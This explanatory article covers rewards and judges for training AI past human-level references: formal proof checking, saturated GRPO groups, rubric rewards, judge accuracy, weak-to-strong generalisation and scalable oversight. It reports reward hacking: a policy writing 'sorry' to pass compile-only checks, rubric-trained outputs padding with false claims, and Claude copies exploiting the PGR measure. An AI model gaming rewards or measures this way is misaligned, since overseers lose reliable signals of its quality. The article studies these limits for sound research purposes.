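In September 2026 an OpenAI system settled whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered about this for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can: under a smooth external force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and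 checking it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

Nobody had a reference solution to compare this proof with, but Lean could check it without one because it accepts any correct proof, regardless of who could have found it. A developer can use the same check as a training reward, giving 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 for anything else. This reward stays accurate even after the policy is better than every mathematician.

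The person who sets the problem doesn't have to be able to solve it either. *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026) describes how the AxiomProver system received the statements of three theorems without solutions and produced both the formal statements and the proofs. The setter also doesn't need to know whether a statement is true. OpenAI gave some groups of agents versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that required a proof, and gave other groups versions that required a disproof.

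People still have to guard against two mistakes. The first is rewarding any code that compiles. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) points out that Lean code can compile with the placeholder "sorry" where a proof should be, so a developer who used this reward would soon have a policy that wrote "sorry". The second is getting the formal statement wrong. Lean checks a proof against that statement, which may differ from the question people meant to ask, and a careless definition can make a deep theorem trivial. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, but the human author personally checked the main definitions and statements. Checking these is much less work than finding the proofs, and it doesn't get harder just because the policy gets better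 at proving things.

### Eight correct answers

A clumsy proof and an illuminating one both earn a reward of 1 if Lean accepts them. Two solutions to a school problem also earn the same reward if both end in the right number. Because these rewards measure only correctness, they can't improve the policy any further once its answers are always correct.

Suppose a policy trained with GRPO generates eight solutions to a problem, and all of them are right. Their rewards are identical, so each one's standardised reward, or advantage, is zero. The problem then affects the policy's update only through the KL penalty, if there is one.

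A policy that solves a problem half the time succeeds on all eight attempts in 0.4 per cent of groups. Developers call these groups saturated. They make up 43 per cent of groups when the success rate is 90 per cent, and 92 per cent when it is 99 per cent.

### Adding wrong answers on purpose

The obvious remedy is harder problems, but good ones with reliable answers take effort to write. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a way for models to keep learning from the old ones. They took about 4,300 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and kept only those that the untrained policy had solved in all eight attempts. They trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these problems alone.

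In their most successful method, the researchers told the policy itself to write incorrect solutions for two of the eight places in each group, and training then treated these as ordinary attempts. With six right answers and two wrong ones, the right ones get an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, general reasoning and following instructions.

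| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| GRPO with deliberately wrong solutions | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| GRPO with only the final answer changed | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| GRPO with three imaginary rewards of 0 | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Ordinary GRPO helped a little even here, presumably because the policy can still fail some problems it has solved eight times in a row. A policy with a 95 per cent success rate on a problem gets eight out of eight about two-thirds of the time, and its occasional later failures provide some contrast.

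The last two rows show that contrast alone is not enough. In the first, the researchers took a correct solution and swapped in a wrong final answer. Training then penalised sound reasoning, and the larger model ended up worse than before training. In the second, they added three zeros to the list of rewards before standardising it. All eight correct solutions got the same positive advantage, so training reinforced whatever the policy already did. The deliberately wrong solutions worked better because they contained actual errors, and training made those errors less likely.

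It is less clear what the larger model learned. Its average on the four mathematics tests was 38.9 with ordinary GRPO and 38.8 with the wrong solutions added, so the whole gain came from the other four tests. Nearly half of it came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where ordinary GRPO lowered the score from 38.9 to 31.3 and the new method raised it to 40.4. Adding the wrong solutions may have mainly kept training from making this model worse. The smaller model did improve at mathematics, from 26.5 to 29.5.

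The method also has inherent limits. The policy can only write the kinds of mistakes it can already produce, and the six correct solutions still tie, so training can't favour the most insightful one. Yang and colleagues tried to break such ties by adding either a reward model's score or a language model's rating of the reasoning. The larger model scored 40.24 with the first and 38.23 with the second, but both additions bring back a judge and its errors. More problems also become saturated during training. In a run that checked for them, 443 more had appeared by step 80.

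### What a rubric leaves out

No program can check whether medical advice is good. A developer can instead break the judgement into a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, each criterion has a weight w, and the judge gives it a mark c of 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ wc / Σ w.

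With a single criterion, "the answer is correct", this is the pass mark used for mathematics.

The researchers wanted rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, so they had language models write them from reference answers. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents and recommends starting with about 150. The rubric awards 5 of its 22 positive points for recommending about 150, so a response that argued well for a different dose would lose those points. The reference answer also doesn't discuss the cause of the acidity, which can change the treatment. No criterion covers the cause either, so a response that investigated it would earn nothing extra.

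Some rubrics are less closely tied to their references. For a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, the reference answer is one sentence long, but the rubric has seven criteria. These include an explanation in terms of polarity and an example involving "immulcifiers", a misspelling copied from the question. The model that wrote the rubric drew on the question and on its own knowledge of chemistry. A rubric can therefore go beyond its reference, but how far it goes is limited by its writer's ability.

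Reference answers made rubrics more useful. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 other conversations. The policy scored 32.0 per cent when trained with rubrics written without reference answers, 35.9 with rubrics written with them, and 34.8 with the physicians' rubrics. It scored 31.7 when trained with a judge that compared outputs directly with the reference, without a rubric.

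Rubrics are also better at listing what an output should contain than what it should avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded the presence of something. During training, the share of these criteria that outputs met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The outputs also became longer and contained more false claims. This is a correlation, but a plausible explanation is that each extra statement is another chance to meet a criterion, and a false one often goes unpenalized.

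A policy can reach a rubric's maximum with plenty left to learn, and if the rubric adds up points, it can also approach the maximum while getting worse. With the weights in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a policy can miss an "essential" criterion worth 1.0 and more than make up for it by meeting four "optional" ones worth 1.2 in total. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that policies learn to make this trade. In medicine, their outputs covered more points but became less appropriate than the untrained model's, judged by physicians' criteria that training hadn't used. Grouping the same criteria into dimensions that an output must satisfy jointly stopped the decline.

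### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Two outputs that each meet one criterion of equal weight get the same reward, even if one of those criteria is trivial and the other defeats almost every attempt. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* addresses this with a method called Rubric Response Theory. An output of quality z meets a criterion of difficulty b and discrimination a with probability

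P = Φ(a(z − b)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. It is S-shaped, like the sigmoid.

A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the wording of the criterion, so the method works on criteria it hasn't seen before. The judge then gives its verdicts, and the program looks for the quality that best explains them. It maximises

Σ log(probability of each verdict) − z² / 2σ²,

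and uses the resulting z as the reward, which GRPO standardises as usual. The last term is a bell-curve prior with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. After each training step, the program also adjusts the network to fit the latest verdicts.

Take a rubric with an easy, a medium and a hard criterion, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 2. An output of quality 0 meets them 84, 50 and 2 per cent of the time. With a and σ both at 1, the formula gives these rewards:

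| Criteria met | Share of criteria | Inferred quality |
|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 33% | −0.27 |
| Hard only | 33% | 0.02 |
| Easy and medium | 67% | 0.50 |
| Easy and hard | 67% | 0.66 |
| All three | 100% | 1.40 |

With the ordinary sigmoid and equal discriminations, outputs that meet the same number of criteria always tie, as pupils do in the Rasch model. Φ instead gives the most weight to the verdicts that are most surprising given the output's quality. An unexpected success therefore earns a large reward, but a judge's mistake can also distort the reward more. If a criterion is so hard that only one output in 30,000 meets it, and the judge wrongly passes one in 1,000, nearly all the passes that earn this large reward are errors. Refitting the network offers some protection, because the false passes would lower its estimate of the criterion's difficulty.

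As with pupils who get full marks, the prior keeps the estimate for a perfect record finite, but all outputs with a perfect record get the same estimate. If all eight outputs in a group meet all three criteria, each gets 1.40 and every advantage is zero again.

The estimates are also not fully absolute, because the prior keeps the average near zero while the network adjusts to the policy's current outputs. When the policy improves, the program can account for it by lowering the difficulties, so an output that earned 1.40 in the first week may earn less in the tenth. This renorming does no harm in GRPO, which uses only differences within a group, but it means that a developer can't measure progress by the average reward.

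The developer can use the same model to choose which criteria to check. For an output of quality 0, the easy, medium and hard criteria provide 0.44, 0.64 and 0.13 units of Fisher information. For an output of quality 2, they provide 0.01, 0.13 and 0.64. The program picks the criterion that provides the most information for the whole group, has the judge check it, updates the estimates and picks again, as an adaptive test does. It therefore stops checking the easy criterion as the policy improves.

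The main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on four sets of medical, scientific and general questions, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The method's outputs met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than those of ordinary GRPO rewarded with the rubric's points. On the medical and science questions, the method gained 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of eight difficulty bands. These included all the hard and very hard bands, where a points total is least informative, but also the medium ones. Its outputs were also shorter, which suggests that the policy relied less on covering every possible point. Checking only the most informative half of the criteria gave almost the same score as ordinary GRPO with all of them and cut the time per training step by about a quarter.

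The gains didn't carry over to two other base models, where the differences from ordinary GRPO were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each result comes from a single training run. The method makes better use of a rubric that can still distinguish between the model's outputs. A developer who has run out of hard criteria has to write more, just as the publisher of an adaptive test has to write more hard questions when the test runs out of them.

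### Criteria that get harder

An easier step is to change the criteria's weights. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close each criterion is to saturation and moves weight from those that outputs already satisfy, such as fluency, to those they don't. This beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 1.4 to 2.5 points depending on the model. But the criteria don't change, so once outputs satisfy all of them, there is no unsatisfied criterion to move weight to.

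*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the saturated criteria. Its 4-billion-parameter policy wrote scripts for short videos. When every output in a group got full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 could replace it with a new one, based on differences between those outputs that the remaining criteria missed. A second model then scored the same outputs on the new criterion before the policy was updated. A criterion on which every output scored badly stayed, since it might describe something the policy still had to learn.

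On 596 new requests, the untrained policy averaged 63.7 out of 100, a policy trained on fixed rubrics averaged 72.0, and one trained on the changing rubrics averaged 75.8. Training worked best when the new criteria penalised a flaw in the current outputs, and reached only 74.0 when they rewarded a desirable quality. GPT-5.4 also did the final scoring, which might favour a policy trained on its criteria, but human readers' blind preferences were consistent with its scores.

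New criteria don't always help. Tian and colleagues also adapted the method of *DR Tulu* (2025), which writes new criteria by contrasting current outputs and selects those whose scores vary most. It scored 70.4, lower than the fixed rubrics. They argue that such selection can discard criteria that were still useful. *DR Tulu* originally used the method to train a model to write research reports, some of which contained irrelevant Python code. No one had planned for this fault, but criteria written during training penalised it until it became less common.

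Harder criteria can also be more specific. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the rubric for a problem about the area of a rectangle began as a list of expected outcomes. By step 350 it named the substitution y = 24 − x and the formula A = 24x − x². A judge can check these easily, but whoever writes them must already have solved the problem, and a policy that solved it a different way might lose marks.

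In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues recommend making rewards accurate on the best answers, and they refine their rubrics by comparing such answers. They collect answers to a prompt, score them with the current rubric and show the best two to GPT-4.1, which adds criteria that distinguish them. They repeat this with the new rubric. On medical questions, a policy trained on the initial rubrics beat a stronger version of its base model 21.7 per cent of the time. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good answers raised this to 22.4 per cent, one pair of great answers to 26.5, and four varied pairs of great answers to 34.4. The great answers came from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter policy.

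### Who can write a harder item

Harder items remove the ceiling that easy ones create, provided the policy sometimes succeeds. If all eight attempts in a group fail, their rewards tie, just as they do when all eight succeed. If the policy proves a theorem once in 100 attempts, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight will contain a success, so the developer needs problems of gradually increasing difficulty rather than a few famous ones.

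Moving to harder theorems requires people or programs that can state new problems precisely, even if they are worse than the policy at proving them. The same is true of any task where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, such as factoring a large number.

A rubric's writer must also notice something that makes one excellent output better than another, and the judge must be able to confirm it. In the work on video scripts, the trained policy scored 75.8, still well below the 89.5 scored by GPT-5, an older relative of the model that wrote the criteria. In *Chasing the Tail*, the rubric writer could study answers better than any the policy produced. In both experiments, a stronger model set a higher standard for a weaker one. *EvoRubrics* (2026) instead trains the rubric writer against the policy, and presents their contest as a source of learning "even without external supervision".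 This can keep the criteria difficult, but a difficult criterion may still reward the wrong thing.

A criterion writer with better information can sometimes make up for having less skill. *DR Tulu* bases its initial criteria on web searches, because a model working from memory mostly writes vague criteria, which a report can satisfy by mentioning a topic or inventing a fact about it. Finding a flaw may also take less skill than avoiding it. For example, a reader can notice that a character in a script knows something she was never told without being able to write a better script. Once the writer can no longer find flaws in the policy's best outputs, every criterion the writer proposes will either be met by all of them or separate them for reasons unrelated to quality.

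## Whether a judge can rank outputs better than those it knows

Someone who can no longer find flaws in the policy's best outputs probably can't rank them either. This limit remains even when the reward scale has no maximum and every comparison is between evenly matched outputs. To train a policy well beyond its reference, a developer needs a judge that can rank outputs that are better than those it learned from.

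### How accuracy depends on the pair

A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the better output. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a particular distribution of pairs, because a reward model may do well on a benchmark's pairs and badly on those the current policy produces. A pair's difficulty depends on how good its outputs are and on how much they differ. If q is their average quality and Δ is the gap between them, a simple model of the judge is

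accuracy = sigmoid(s(q) × Δ),

where s(q) is the judge's sensitivity at that level of quality. It has the same role as a test question's discrimination. To measure it, a developer needs quality scores from a source other than the judge, such as a panel of experts or an automatic check.

A judge with a sensitivity of 1 picks the better of two outputs 73 per cent of the time when their quality differs by one point, and 52.5 per cent of the time when it differs by a tenth of a point. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.1 is right only 52.5 per cent of the time when the difference is a full point. Low accuracy can therefore mean either that the outputs are nearly equal, so mistakes matter little, or that the judge is missing a real improvement.

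In both cases the reward is mostly noise. Suppose an output receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the judge's accuracy is p. The better output's average reward is 2p − 1, and quality explains (2p − 1)² of the variation in rewards. The last column shows how many verdicts it takes for that average to be two standard errors above zero.

| Accuracy | Better output's average reward | Variation explained by quality | Verdicts needed |
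|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 64% | 3 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 21% | 15 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 4% | 96 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 1% | 400 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 0.04% | 10,000 |

Random noise in the judge's choices only slows training, but a bias can change what the model learns. Suppose the judge picks the better of two outputs 51 per cent of the time, and the longer of two equally good outputs 55 per cent of the time. The average reward is then 0.02 for being better and 0.10 for being longer, so training mostly makes the outputs longer.

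In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had language models compare pairs of school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, and showed each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text both times for 96 per cent of the pairs in the quarter with the widest gaps between texts, but for only 66 per cent in the quarter with the narrowest. Brocai and Becker argue that developers should choose judges mainly by their performance on wide gaps, because mistakes on close pairs barely affect an overall ranking. This makes sense for ranking texts or models, but in training, a policy's outputs for one prompt are often close in quality, so the close pairs matter more.

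### Agents that beat their demonstrations

Atari video games provide some early evidence that a judge can rank performances that are better than any it has seen. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained a judge for each game on twelve recordings of mediocre play, ranked from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as a reward model to train a network that scores every screen, so that better recordings get higher totals. They hid the game's score and the number of lives, so the network had to rely on other signs of good play. They then trained a new agent to maximise the network's total.

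| Game | Best recording | Trained agent | Judge accurate on better play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Yes |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Yes |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Less so |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Less so |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Less so |

The agents beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, counting only the best of three training runs. The last column compares the judge's scores for recordings of much better play with the true scores. In Q*bert, the agent did very well despite a poor judge because it found a repeatable way to score points by making an enemy jump off the edge. Beating the demonstrations therefore doesn't prove that the judge can rank play better than the demonstrations.

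T-REX didn't need perfect rankings. In a simulated hopping task, it still worked when up to about 15 per cent of pairs were ranked wrongly. When crowdworkers ranked the Atari recordings, they ordered 63 to 88 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and the agents still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, trained a judge without human rankings. Their method, D-REX, trains a network to imitate the demonstrations, then makes its play steadily worse by replacing more and more of its moves with random ones. The judge learns from the resulting ranking. Agents trained with this judge beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that extra randomness may not always make performance steadily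 worse in more complex tasks.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator:

best possible total − demonstrator's total > optimisation error + 2e / (1 − γ).

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 0.99 and perfect play earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 100. Ignoring optimisation error, the guarantee holds for reward errors of up to 0.25 per step if the demonstrator totals 50, but only up to 0.01 if the demonstrator totals 98. So a good demonstrator is harder to beat reliably. An agent can improve on the demonstrator without meeting the condition, but the demonstrations alone can't confirm that the condition is met, because e includes errors in situations that no demonstration reached.

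### Students that beat their teachers

The Atari judges had to learn what good play looks like from a few recordings. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text, so new labels may only need to draw out what it has already learned. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The large model almost always outperformed the small one.

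They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the PGR is 0.5. If the teacher scores 70 instead, the same student has a PGR of 0.25. PGR therefore measures the student's score relative to both the teacher's score and the ceiling. A student with a PGR of 1 has matched the ceiling but may still do the task badly.

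On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing with the weakest teachers to over 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent on the task most relevant to judging, which was predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

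The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the wrong labels. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions reduced this copying. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, likewise concludes that the student shouldn't train for too long, and that the teacher must generalise well and express suitable levels of confidence.

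Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make the problem look too easy, because the large models had read plenty of text by people who could do these tasks, whereas there may be no examples of superhuman work to learn from. In an image-recognition test, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell steadily as the teacher became weaker relative to the student.

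In 2026 Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Copies of Claude then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that there were nine copies and that they could use an evaluation server. But according to gentic.news, the winning method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to a production version of Claude.

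Anthropic also found that the copies had exploited the measure in unexpected ways. It now thinks the main bottleneck is designing measures that such agents can't overfit. Computing PGR requires correct labels, which people may not have for work they can't assess themselves.

Weak labels can also be enough to train a policy. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 30 per cent of a set of human preferences and then labelled the rest. Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained on those labels using a method that accounts for the labeller's confidence, beat their starting versions in an average of 56.6 per cent of comparisons. Training on the human labels gave 53.9 per cent. However, another preference model judged the outputs, so the comparison doesn't show that people would agree.

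Small gains like these should be checked against a control. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) trained a small model with rewards from verifiers of different sizes. Even a verifier with random weights, which had learned nothing about quality, raised the model's win rate from 50 to 55.8 per cent. Every trained verifier raised it further, and larger ones generally helped more, so what the verifier had learned also mattered.

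### Judging strong outputs

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found signs of a judge's ceiling in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). When they selected pairs in which both outputs scored above a threshold, the reward model predicted people's choices less accurately the higher they set the threshold. They suggest that distinguishing sophisticated answers may take more ability, that the training data contain few such answers, and that two high-scoring answers usually differ less. Only the first explanation would imply a ceiling in the judge itself, because more data could make up for the lack of examples and the small differences are a property of the answers.

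*Variation in Verification* (2025) comes nearer to separating quality from closeness, because every answer it used was either right or wrong. Fifteen language models checked answers written by fifteen models of varying ability. When the writers were more capable, the checkers accepted almost all of the correct answers but caught far fewer of the wrong ones. Stronger writers made fewer superficial errors, so their remaining mistakes were probably harder to spot. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested judges on deliberately flawed answers and also found that subtler flaws were harder for them, but the correlation was only about 0.12. Most of the flaws were rated very subtle, so there was little variation in subtlety to measure.

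A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still misjudge the policy it is training. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained ten policies and ten reward models of varying quality and combined them in RLHF. Beyond a certain point, better policies and better reward models no longer gave better results. They then had two of the policies answer 1,000 prompts and compared the best reward model's preferences with people's. Its preferences differed from theirs on roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the pairs. An accuracy of 60 to 65 per cent means that quality explains only 4 to 9 per cent of the variation in win-or-loss rewards, yet the same model could tell good stored answers from bad ones. Making the models larger didn't remove the problem, but leaving out the prompts where people and the reward model disagreed improved the trained policy.

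Rubrics have the same difficulty. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues measured how often rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's preferences. The initial rubrics did so on 66.2 per cent of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3 per cent of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is below 50 per cent because ties counted as errors, not because the rubrics usually preferred the worse answer. Refining the rubrics raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to at most 49.2 per cent.

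Language models that judge without a rubric also struggle with difficult pairs. *JudgeBench* (2024) found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, did only slightly better than guessing on hard questions with objectively correct answers. More recent judges are better, but their accuracy is still uneven. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges classified about 96 per cent of all items correctly but only about 64 per cent of those labelled ambiguous, and changing the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that a high reasoning setting changed each judge's overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

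Some of the disagreement between judges arises when one scores two answers equally and the other does not. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the factual accuracy of both answers in 1,373 pairs. Their scores agreed on which answer was more accurate, or that the two were tied, in 58 per cent of the pairs. Among pairs that neither judge scored as a tie, they agreed in 84 per cent.

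Reward models often give different scores to outputs they can't tell apart, according to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), which calls this oversensitivity. GRPO then magnifies these arbitrary differences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both above any wrong answer.

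For most other questions in the benchmark, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. The best model averaged 84.1 per cent overall, but only 66.3 per cent on precise instructions such as answering without the letter u. A short program can check that instruction perfectly, so developers can sometimes avoid the judge's ceiling by replacing the judge with a program.

### When the same feature keeps working

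Judges learn which features accompany better outputs in their training pairs. They can rank stronger outputs correctly if those features still accompany better ones. This holds in the Atari game Breakout, where players score by breaking bricks at every skill level. It fails in Pong, where the first player to reach 21 points wins. The best T-REX recording was a loss by six points, and among losing players a longer game is a sign of skill, since losing 21–15 takes longer than losing 21–0. Among winning players a shorter game is the sign of skill, since winning 21–0 takes less time than winning 21–15. The judge had learned to prefer long games without a clear winner, and the trained agent still lost by two points on average.

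A reward model that has learned from short answers to favour length can keep favouring it in much longer ones. Where extra length makes an answer worse, the reward model's sensitivity is negative, meaning that its scores rise as quality falls, and training a model to raise those scores lowers quality.

Bai and colleagues give an example with two answers, both written by people, to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted to not knowing. The other was fluent and detailed but wrongly put the number of electoral votes needed to win at 250, when it is 270. Their reward models strongly preferred the second. These models had been trained on model-written answers, among which detail and fluency probably did go with quality.

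Weak-to-strong generalisation fits the same account. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses it as drawing out a feature that the strong model has already learned. On many of the language tasks, that feature is whether a statement is correct, and correctness means the same thing for easy and hard examples. Human preferences also depend on length, tone and much else, which may be why students recovered so little of the gap when predicting preferences.

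A developer can test for this by training the judge on comparisons between weaker outputs and then measuring its accuracy on stronger ones. The gaps in quality between paired outputs should be similar in both sets, because closer outputs are harder to rank. The test needs experts or an automatic check to establish which of the stronger outputs is better, so it only works up to the level they can assess, though methods such as debate aim to raise that level. A judge can also pass at every level tested and fail at the next. For example, the Pong judge could have passed any test that used only losing players.

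## Overseeing systems that outperform people

For much skilled work, the best available reference is a professional's work, and the most trusted judge is another professional. When a system becomes better than people at such work, it can surpass its reference at about the same time as its judges lose the ability to assess it reliably.

### Professionals as the norm group

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a test that compares AI systems with professionals. People in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers, wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. They had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task requires a finished product, such as a legal brief or a care plan. A professional and an AI system each produce a version, and other members of the occupation compare the two without knowing which is which.

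In the first results, on a sample of 220 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of its comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Because ties count as successes, a system exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50 per cent. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, it would score 55 per cent.

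A score near 100 per cent would show that a system nearly always matches or beats professionals, but not how far it surpasses them. Distinguishing a 98 per cent win rate from a 99 per cent win rate by two standard errors would take about 1,200 comparisons for each system, or more than five for every task in the sample. Nearly all of those comparisons would be wins.

The graders' disagreements also limit the score. Two professionals grading the same pair agreed about 71 per cent of the time. Leaving ties aside, if each grader independently picked the better work with the same probability, that probability would be about 82 per cent. A system that did better work every time would then win only about 82 per cent of comparisons. Graders probably agree more when the gap in quality is wide, so the real limit should be higher, though it is unlikely to be 100 per cent. Tests with answer keys have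 a similar limit. Scores on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, stalled at around 93 per cent because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

For OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians wrote answers to some of the benchmark's 5,000 medical conversations, either from scratch or after reading answers by AI models, and OpenAI scored the results against the benchmark's rubrics. When physicians started from AI answers, they improved on those from models available in September 2024, but on average they did not improve on those from April 2025 models.

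This result doesn't show that the newer models knew more medicine than the physicians. Physicians don't usually write long chat replies, and a rubric that rewards coverage penalises short ones. The result still matters for oversight, because a physician who can't improve an answer may not recognise a better one either.

Professionals who work with AI are a stronger norm group than professionals who work alone. If GDPval's professionals used the latest models, the reference would improve as the models did, and the win rate would fall back towards 50%. The win rate would then measure what a system adds to a professional who already has AI help, rather than whether the system outperforms people.

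### Helping the judge

A judge may be able to assess difficult work with help, and even modest help can matter. If help raises a judge's accuracy on close pairs from 60 to 70 per cent, the number of verdicts needed to reliably identify the better output falls from 96 to 21.

A model can help people judge work by writing a critique, which points out possible flaws for a person to check. OpenAI researchers found in 2022 that people who read model-written critiques of summaries noticed about 50 per cent more flaws. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time when the code contained naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. A critique therefore helps most when the reviewer can check the alleged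 flaw. A reviewer can run the code to check a claim that line 40 divides by zero, but has little way to check a claim that a strategy will fail in five years.

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The idea is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so a judge who couldn't have found the error can recognise it once an opponent points it out. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the debaters had read a story that the judges hadn't. Human judges answered questions about the story correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one.

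Those judges lacked information, not ability, and a quotation from the story could settle many disputes. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks that year. It helped language model judges when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information and the debaters were more capable than the judge. The second case is closer to a person judging a superhuman system.

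A third approach is to divide the work into pieces small enough to judge. In 2021 OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising those summaries, and so on. Labellers could judge each piece without reading the book. The final summaries were sensible but matched human quality for only about 5 per cent of books. A theme that runs through a novel may not stand out in any one passage, so a summary can lose it even if every labeller judges well.

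Reasoning divides more naturally into steps. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an ordinary reward model scores only the result. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers get labels for the steps. People checked each step by hand for one dataset, PRM800K, but later projects automated much of this. One method, OmegaPRM, searches for the first mistake by repeatedly halving the solution. A model finishes the solution many times from the halfway point. If some attempts reach the right answer, the first half is probably sound and the mistake comes later. Four rounds of halving can locate the mistake among 16 steps, but the method works only if the right answer is already known.

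Dividing the work doesn't remove the need for accurate judgement. A checker that misses 1 per cent of faulty steps will usually catch a single mistake, but checking steps one at a time won't reveal a harmful plan made up of twenty sound steps.
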